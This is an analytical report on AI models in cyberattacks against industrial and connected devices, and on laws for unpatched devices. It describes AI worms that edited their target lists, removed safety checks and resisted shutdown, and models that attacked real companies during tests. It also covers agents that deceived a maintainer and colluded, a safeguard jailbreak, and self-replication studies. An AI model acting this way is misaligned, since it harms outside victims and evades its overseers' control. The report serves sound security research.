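PNNL estimates that Claude reduced the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. If "several weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, Claude was 40 times as fast. Like Forescout's 90 hours, the three hours exclude the time it took to build the system. The researchers also had a realistic plant to practise on and knew which attack they wanted to re-create. An attacker at an unfamiliar utility would have neither advantage, so the exercise is better evidence of how AI could help defenders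 rehearse than of how it could help attackers.

### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far models get without such help. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model starts with access to the network and has to get through ordinary office systems before it reaches the industrial part.

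In AISI's early tests, no model released up to February 2026 averaged more than 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. It got stuck in the office part, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that the result does not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part.

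By May AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the same version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the April version, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between.

The jump was part of a wider acceleration. AISI also tests models on shorter security tasks and estimates the longest tasks they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could no longer measure their limits, even with its longest tasks of up to 12 hours.

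Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and does not affect the next, six attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

In a real plant, a failed attempt would often affect the next one, because it might alert the staff. AISI's two ranges had no active defenders and few of the security tools companies normally use, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also made sure that a route to the target existed, whereas an attacker on a real network can spend weeks looking for a route that doesn't exist.

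*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab's study of other simulated networks, suggests that these omissions matter. It found that models could get around some defences but left warning signs when they did. They also performed very differently from one attempt to the next and struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in.

Failed attacks can also do damage, which AISI's success counts would miss. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected messages, so an agent that never reaches its goal might still interrupt a water supply. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, makes this point about attacks on industrial systems in general.

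### Results since May

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, addresses some of the objections to Cooling Tower, but it simulates an office network. Despite the name, the fictional company that owns the network does sensitive commercial research and is not a power plant. AISI hardened the network and did not deliberately build in a route to the target. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

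A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60% less than with GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy's computers ran automatic security software, but there was still no person or AI system responding to alarms. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, the results make it less likely that the office part of an industrial network, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck in April, would stop the best current models for long.

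In October 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen announced the results of testing AI models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. They adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says the models also moved the equipment within the 16 minutes.

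The security company Frenos tested planning alone. It gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a particular objective. Three of the models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how dangerous it is at this task. Frenos didn't name the models, which makes the results hard to compare with AISI's. A plan that succeeded in the test could also fail at a real plant if the information about the plant is wrong or out of date. But Sabin notes that Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and the company's co-founder thinks a better one could have improved the results.

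An attacker may not be able to use the strongest models for this, because their developers can refuse requests and close accounts. These measures are imperfect. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious security request they tried, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Developers have even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.

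AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, the model that ToxNetV2's developer connected to a botnet, ranked first among them. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned that open-weight models might not match so large a jump within the usual gap. The Frenos results from October support this warning, as the best open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, far below the leading group.

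Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI calculated that a long attempt at one of its ranges cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which was less capable.

### Does a lack of plant knowledge still hold attackers back?

Help Net Security argues that attackers' ignorance of the machinery has long held back industrial sabotage, and that this barrier began to fall at Monterrey. In its view, Claude supplied "exactly the ingredient" that attackers had been short of, because it could recognise a gateway and explain why it mattered.

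Someone can recognise every industrial product on a network without knowing how to damage the plant. Claude knew what vNode was, whereas the intruder who destroyed the compressors at the Israeli food producer knew which settings would ruin them. Claude never got far enough at Monterrey to show whether it could have helped an intruder damage the plant.

The need for general engineering knowledge is probably less of a barrier to attackers than it was. AI models learn from textbooks, manuals and technical forums, and can explain an unfamiliar machine to anyone. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks says that attackers might once have needed to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals before they could target it successfully. Booz Allen's results are consistent with this, because its models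 could operate equipment on systems that were new to them.

Two models got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower in April, so their runs don't show whether they knew enough to complete the industrial part. The three complete runs in May are better evidence, because Mythos Preview must have handled the industrial steps too. But they show only that it could carry out an attack that AISI had designed to be possible.

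Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get. Textbooks don't cover how one town's pumps connect, what its staff do when an alarm sounds, or which mechanical valve will open regardless of what the controller does. An attacker can find some of this in the utility's documents or in the programs on its controllers, and AI is well suited to reading both. The intruder at Monterrey was already using GPT models to process stolen files. Engineering firms and other suppliers also hold detailed documentation on many plants, and SANS, a security training organisation, warns that attackers increasingly target them.

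Help Net Security also reports a more speculative worry from Kaspersky's researchers. Industrial companies ask public AI models for help with their equipment, and the researchers expect that attackers will eventually use the knowledge accumulating there against them. A model would have to learn details of a plant from its engineers' questions and later reveal them to an attacker, who would learn more by stealing the engineers' files.

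Even an attacker with good documents needs to know whether a plan will work. PNNL could repeat an attack on its model plant until it succeeded, but few attackers have anything similar. Paganini (2026) reports in *$536 and 8 Hours* that AI-written code accidentally destroyed one of the WAGO controllers in Forescout's test. Such an accident would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to break something, but it would end an attempt to cause a particular fault in that controller.

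The argument that attackers need plant knowledge applies to deliberate, well-aimed damage. AI can make cruder attacks, such as the July 2026 lockouts at American water utilities, more common by finding more controllers and writing the scripts, even without knowledge of how a treatment plant works.

There is still no public case of an AI model supplying the knowledge that made well-aimed damage possible. When Dragos published its account of Monterrey, it wrote that it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt industrial systems autonomously, and that fear and hype had sometimes distorted the discussion. Laboratory results since then have been much stronger, so the lack of cases is less reassuring than it was in May. The lack of cases may also partly reflect what attackers want. The Monterrey intruder was after data and gave up on the gateway once the likely passwords had failed. A state that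 wanted to damage a waterworks would probably have kept trying, and it could also hire engineers.

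## Agents that spread or act beyond their instructions

At Monterrey, a person gave the orders, even if Claude suggested some of them, but agents can also act with much less direction. Someone might release an agent to spread from machine to machine by itself, or an agent might take a step that nobody asked for. These are different dangers, though news reports tend to treat them as one. An agent that can copy itself when told to will not necessarily do so without being told. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability "capability" and the inclination "propensity". Researchers have measured capability in laboratories, while much of the recent evidence on propensity comes from security tests that went wrong.

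### A worm that adapts to each machine

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Mirai tried passwords from the same list on every device it found. In June 2026, researchers led from the University of Toronto described a worm that instead uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They have not named the model, and they left much of the worm's design out of the paper to avoid helping criminals.

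The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Twenty represented Linux servers and workstations, five represented Linux machines with GPUs, four represented Windows servers and four represented Internet of Things devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with nobody guiding the worm.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62%). The paper reports full control of 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified, rather than by the 33 machines.

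About a third of the worm's attempts succeeded (337 of 996, according to the paper's list of targets). The paper's headline success rate of 44% seems to leave out attempts in which the worm never found the weakness. The worm got as far as it did because its copies kept trying, but it still took over two of the machines only once each in 15 runs.

The worm was also slow. Guan and colleagues report that it took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Mirai infected tens of thousands of devices within a day. The worm might have taken even longer if the researchers hadn't supplied it with plenty of computing power from outside the network.

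The four simulated devices were a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. The worm took over the printer in 14 of the 15 runs, the gateway and the sensor in 13 each, and the camera in 10. In total, it made 50 of a possible 60 device takeovers, or 83%, a higher share than for the network as a whole.

This result is weaker evidence about real devices than it seems. The researchers planted the kinds of weaknesses that are common in real products, such as a factory password on the printer, but each "device" was a virtual machine running an ordinary small version of Linux. A real camera may have an unusual processor, little memory and firmware that lacks the programs a worm needs, so copying anything onto it could be much harder.

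None of the four devices ran the language model. None of the 33 machines in the main experiment did, because the researchers had too few GPUs to equip 15 networks at once. The worm's copies used a shared pool of GPUs outside the network. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm the passwords to machines with real GPUs, and it set up a working copy with its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm can therefore break into machines and set up its own model on them, but it did these in separate experiments, and the paper combines the two results to claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computers.

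Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about them, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Such a worm would leave owners who install updates less time to do so before an attack. This would matter less for a device past its end of life, which no longer gets updates.

The test network was easier to infect than most real ones. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could contact all the others. The worm differs from Mirai in that fixing one flaw would not stop it. Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, but this was also true of Mirai.

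The worm also did things the researchers had not asked it to do. Several times, it edited a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, or removed a safety check from its own code after the check had stopped a copy from starting. In two runs, it arranged for its copies to restart if someone stopped them. It never left the laboratory, because the main barriers ran on a part of the system it could not change.

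One accident shows how hard such a worm might be to remove. The researchers had accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread rapidly once it found them. When they shut it down, they missed one copy, which spread through the network again. They excluded this run from their results.

### Palisade's replication test

A month earlier, Palisade Research, an American group that studies the risks of AI, had published a test of whether an agent could install a complete, working copy of a language model on a computer it had broken into. Air and colleagues told each agent to take over a web server and set up the copy there. They counted a run as a success only if the copy answered a request.

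Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). With refusals included, the success rate was about 73% for Opus 4.6, which rarely refused, and 15% for GPT-5.4, which refused in more than half of its 82 runs.

Both models installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copying themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' files on their own systems. When Qwen models ran the attack, they did copy themselves. The most successful, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse.

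In another demonstration, the same Qwen model started on a computer in Canada and, from a single instruction, set up copies in the United States, Finland and India in turn. This took two hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared all the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target, and they stopped the experiment after the third copy.

Results improved quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only two of 36 runs. Both companies have released stronger models since the test, so the published rates probably understate what current models can do under the same conditions.

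Given those conditions, several outside experts thought the result sounded more alarming than it was. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes the attack as a series of fairly standard break-in steps. He points out that a large model's files are enormous and that moving them through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the system "more a worm with a planner attached". The security expert O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, notes that the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities for the models to find. He knows of no case outside a laboratory in which malware copied a language model along with itself.

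Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers had one simple flaw each and no defences, and that the web application held the login details the agent needed next, which is rare in practice. The largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so only a server with powerful GPUs could run it. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding such servers that are also reachable and vulnerable, which they did not test.

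The experts' objections concern what an agent could achieve in the real world, not whether it would try. In a 2025 report that Air and colleagues cite, AISI found that models' success at replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, but it had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate. Other studies that Air and colleagues cite did find attempts, under conditions that researchers had set up to provoke them. In one, models sometimes tried to copy themselves after learning that their operators would replace them. Together, these results suggest that whether a model tries to replicate depends heavily on the situation.

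### Why a router cannot hold the model

To run a language model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, in memory. Compression can reduce each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. At that size, a model with 14 billion parameters, about half as many as the smallest one that succeeded in the Palisade test, takes up 7 gigabytes. A router with 256 megabytes of memory could hold about a twenty-seventh of that, even if it ran nothing else.

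Adding storage would not help much. If the router kept the model on a USB drive and read it piece by piece, it would have to read about 7 gigabytes for each word or part of a word the model wrote, because a typical model uses nearly all its parameters each time. At an assumed 20 megabytes per second, that takes almost six minutes. If attacking one machine took 300 requests to the model, each with a 300-word answer (both figures are invented), the router would need about a year.

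Smaller models are getting better. Of two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, the older completed the Palisade test in none of 25 runs, and its successor in four of 31. But 256 megabytes of memory holds only about 500 million parameters at 4 bits each, roughly a fiftieth of the number in the smallest successful model. Television boxes often have between one and four gigabytes, still too little for a 14-billion-parameter model. Cheap sensors and plugs have far less memory than a router.

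An agent can attack a device, such as a camera, that has too little memory to run a model, because the model can run elsewhere. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers during the Monterrey intrusion, and ToxNetV2's model runs in a data centre. TuxBot, which a model helped to write, needs no model once it is running.

### Real companies, entered during tests

In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. OpenAI was the first, announcing on 21 July that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes the three incidents it found among 141,006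 test runs. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth, which had happened in January.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, built by the security company Irregular, were connected to the internet by mistake.

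In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target and attacked the real company instead in four runs. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install software written in Python. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because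 the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

The third incident involved an unreleased Anthropic research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It has had less scrutiny so far, but Anthropic does not consider it worse than the others.

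Meta and Google had similar incidents. According to IBM, which cites Reuters, a configuration mistake gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular, which was also running that test, said the model had not escaped its test environment or used a sophisticated attack. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered the servers of three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular, and reportedly took no information. Google confirmed this only in September. Until then, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), it had been one of the few leading AI companies with no known lapse of this kind.

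OpenAI also reported that in July, during one of Irregular's tests, OpenAI's models found and used login details for a real website, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. Because the same testing company was involved in incidents at four AI developers, those incidents are not independent evidence of weak test security. Irregular's mistakes explain how the models got online, but they don't explain what the models did once they had access.

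### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' behaviour. It argued that the models had been misinformed and had done what the exercise asked. It also thought newer models might behave better, because the research model had stopped.

Anthropic had changed its mind by September, after its investigators restarted the models from various points in the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the investigators made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually continued its attack when they reran it, so it may originally have stopped by chance.

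Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if someone had cut off the internet access as intended.

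Anthropic was judging its own products, but its second explanation is less flattering than its first and rests on more evidence. It has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access to its records and staff. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models' output correctly identified the scenario as a simulation before they did harm.

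### The AISI incident

In the UK incident, by contrast, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models in July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, though that is only about nine runs each.

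In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. Agents also tried prompt injection against other AI systems. One agent left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used those messages. Anthropic had not seen agents conceal their actions or cooperate with each other in its own four incidents.

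AISI found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that its own choices contributed to the agents' behavior, and that faulty instructions in some runs led the agents to believe they could not solve the exercise within its limits. But agents behaved this way even in some runs with correct instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI can't say to what extent the agents understood that the people were real.

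In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior". The term fits these cases because the agents were trying to do what their operators had asked, which was to break into something, but chose other targets and other means. None of them is known to have copied itself to another machine. The agents in Toronto and in the Palisade test did copy themselves, but they had instructions to do so.

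### No embedded devices among the known victims

In these incidents, the models entered companies' servers, web applications and databases, and targeted a software library and an open-source project. No public account mentions a router, camera, industrial controller or other embedded device as a victim. Some of the 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned may have been embedded devices, but the system it broke into was not.

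This is weak evidence that agents would leave such devices alone. The exercises were about company networks, so the models looked for company servers. The models also needed little skill to get in. Anthropic reports that Claude relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login, and both are common in embedded devices.

In the tests, agents with reduced safeguards and a connection to the internet were told to attack. A household assistant that controls the lights is not told to attack anything, and Anthropic considers the behaviour seen in the tests unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

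If a water utility used an AI agent to test its defences, the conditions would be much closer to those of the incidents. The agent would have instructions to break in, access to a live network and probably fewer safeguards than usual. Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was a permitted target because the model could reach it. An agent that made the same assumption at a waterworks could start testing a controller while it was running a pump.

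## Laws and defences for devices that will not be patched

Botnet operators, saboteurs and AI agents that misjudge their limits can all use the same factory passwords and old flaws. Governments have begun to make manufacturers responsible for these weaknesses. The European Union and the United Kingdom regulate how manufacturers secure and support connected products, while the United States has a voluntary security label and restrictions on foreign-made routers. These measures are meant to strengthen the incentive to patch firmware, but they mostly apply to devices not yet sold.

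| Measure | Who it applies to | Main requirement | Start date | Maximum penalty | Devices already in homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Makers of connected products sold in the EU | Report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Covered |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: main duties | The same makers, with lighter duties for importers and sellers | Secure design, and security updates for at least five years in most cases | 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Not covered unless substantially modified |
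| UK product security regime | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer devices | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published end date for updates | 29 April 2024 | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | Not covered |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Makers that choose to apply | Pass a security assessment | Not yet on sale | Mainly loss of the label | Not covered |
| US router restrictions | Makers of foreign-produced consumer routers | Get an exemption before selling a new model | 23 March 2026 | No legal sale of the new model | May receive updates until at least 2029 |

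Where the EU and UK maximum fines give two amounts, the higher one applies.

### What the EU requires now

The first duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) concern reporting. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to meet them. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix, or within about a month for a severe incident.

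The article of the law that Brombach (2026) quotes in *CRA Reporting* requires these reports to go to ENISA and a national response team, though he calls them public. Another clause requires the maker to tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market, so it is the main part of the CRA that can help people with the devices they own today. But it applies only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw. Kaiser knows of no real attacks using the Broadcom Wi-Fi flaw, so the makers of the affected Belgian routers would not have to report it. The duty also starts only once the maker becomes aware of an attack, and a company that sells $40 television boxes may not look for attacks.

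The maker of an old product has to report the flaw but does not have to fix it. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reporting duty may still increase the pressure to fix flaws, because until now companies have mostly shared such information voluntarily. This is plausible for a large company that regulators deal with regularly, but less likely for one that has stopped trading in Europe.

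While the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract spies and criminals. Each flaw in it is already known to at least one attacker, which limits the harm a leak could do, but a leak could still expose the flaws to many more. The final law lets national teams delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

### What changes in December 2027

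The main duties, which are much broader, will require makers to sell products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and, where appropriate, switch on automatic security updates. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that products will carry the CE mark to show that they comply, and that some products especially important for security may need an outside assessment first. National authorities will enforce the rules and can order a recall.

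Makers will also have to fix flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends, and the device must notify them when that date arrives, if technically feasible. Tay complained that routers give no such warning.

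*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes makers as responsible throughout a product's "full operational lifecycle", which may overstate their duty under the law. If people kept routers for ten years and every maker ended support at the five-year minimum, half of the routers in use would have no support, however long the law had been in force. But the law's preamble lists routers among the products that people often use for longer than five years, so a maker that ended router support at five years would be taking a legal risk.

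The deadline applies to each unit, so a maker can't keep supplying new units of an insecure old model after December 2027. Units already in people's homes are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so the law doesn't require makers to patch the 1.56 million Belgian routers.

Companies have lobbied for changes to the CRA, but neither its start dates nor its main duties have changed. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, complained in February that the EU's package of amendments to its digital laws left the CRA "untouched", and German industry asked for a postponement. A provision applicable since August aligns the cybersecurity requirement in the EU's AI Act with the CRA (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*), but this does little to protect old routers.

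The technical standards that will specify how makers can meet the law's general requirements, such as secure default settings, are behind schedule. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* reports that in July the European Commission proposed giving the drafters two more months. That would leave makers two fewer months to redesign their products.

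There is little evidence yet of how well companies comply, since the reporting duty is less than three months old. In a survey quoted in Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the CRA, a higher share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and benefits from worried customers. The survey also covered software producers in general, so device makers may be better informed. They had little time to practise, because the reporting website was not yet available when Brombach wrote on 3 September, eight days before the deadline. Markovic confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) that it was working by 14 September.

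### Britain's three rules

The UK's rules are older and narrower. Since April 2024, makers of consumer devices have had to give each unit its own password or let the owner choose one, publish a contact for people who find flaws, and state how long the product will get security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can stop sales or order a recall if a company breaks these rules.

The password rule would have kept Mirai out of most of the devices it infected. The update rule is much weaker because it sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by announcing one month of updates. The rule does let shoppers compare cameras by how long they will receive updates, if they know where to find the announced period.

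Two years after the regime began, Tay and colleagues still had trouble finding out when makers had stopped supporting their routers. This shows that the regime has done little for owners of older devices. It doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because British shops had stopped selling many of those models before 2024.

### The American label

In January 2025, the White House (2025) launched the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Shoppers still can't use it. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew after FCC chairman Brendan Carr investigated its connections to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026).

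In April 2026, the FCC named the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit, as the replacement (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). FCC staff were still reviewing UL's technical recommendations at the time. DiMolfetta reported in October that FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (*FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, 2026). The FCC then asked for comments on the label's design, how makers should renew it and how to check products after they go on sale (Geller, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, 2026).

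Checks after sale are important for devices that run for years. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a certificate covers the tested version and configuration, and doesn't show whether the product is secure today. A camera could earn the label in 2027, get no updates after 2029 and still have the shield logo on its box in 2032. A dishonest maker can also behave well during the test, as Videostrong did when Google certified its television boxes.

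A voluntary label helps most if nearly all careful makers use it, because shoppers then have reason to suspect any product without one.

### Foreign-made routers

On 23 March 2026 the FCC added all foreign-produced consumer routers to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security. New models on the list can't get the radio authorisation required for sale. Models already authorised can stay on the market, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Crowell & Moring's *Firewall Up* (2026) adds that the decision does not ban or recall routers already in use.

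It nearly stopped those routers from getting security updates. Under a rule the FCC had adopted five months earlier, makers may not change equipment on the Covered List, and a firmware update counts as a change. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, waived the rule to allow updates until March 2027.

In May the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029 and widened it to cover more substantial software changes. The office promised to recommend a permanent rule, but *Covered List Roundup*, also from Wiley, described the permanent rules for older equipment as still pending in late October. A router bought in early 2026 and kept for eight years will be in use until 2034, five years after the current waiver may end. The waiver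 also only permits updates and does not require makers to write them.

Makers can apply for exemptions for new models. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), exemptions last up to 18 months, and applicants must disclose their ownership and supply chain and submit a plan to manufacture in the United States. Many makers will probably need one, because no consumer Wi-Fi router is entirely American-made, according to the headline of Hively (2026).

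These restrictions might keep out a company like Videostrong, which built a backdoor into its own products, but they do much less about ordinary neglect. Broadcom, an American company, was responsible for the Wi-Fi flaw in the Belgian routers and decided not to give it a CVE number. The restrictions may also keep old designs on sale longer, because a maker can go on selling a model from 2023 but needs an exemption for its successor. By contrast, new units of an old model sold in the EU will have to meet current requirements from December 2027.

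### Separating devices on the network

Owners can reduce the risk from an unpatched device by controlling what can contact it. Lee argues that this works especially well for industrial equipment because its communications are predictable. A pump controller may exchange messages with only one operator's screen and one engineer's computer, so a utility can block all other traffic without disrupting the pump.

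Administrators first need to find out what is on the network. They can then divide one physical network into several virtual ones and list which machines may send messages between them. Most business network equipment can already do this, so the work mainly requires staff time. Someone has to identify every legitimate connection first, because missing one could stop production.

This would have blocked much of the Iran-affiliated group's campaign against PLCs, because the group sent programming commands from rented servers and the network would have accepted them only from the engineer's computer. An intruder who took over that computer could still get through.

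The simplest way to separate devices in a home is the guest network that many routers offer. An owner can put cameras and television boxes on it and keep phones and laptops on the main network. But if the owner also gives visitors the guest password, their phones may share a network with the television boxes, and Kimwolf spread through apps on such phones. Some routers stop devices on the guest network from contacting each other, which prevents this kind of spread but can also stop a phone from casting video to the television.

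Putting a device on a separate network also doesn't protect other internet users if the device is already infected. A camera on a guest network can still flood a website with traffic because it has internet access. Internet engineers published a standard for this problem in 2019. The maker lists the servers its device needs, and the router blocks all others. This suits a simple light bulb better than a television box, which may contact thousands of servers. A dishonest maker could also put its own control servers on the list.

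### Filtering, and supposed air gaps

A firewall in front of the device can also inspect the contents of messages and discard known attacks. Lee calls this "virtual patching", because it blocks the attack without fixing the flaw. One firewall can protect a group of devices, including those with no maker left to write a fix.

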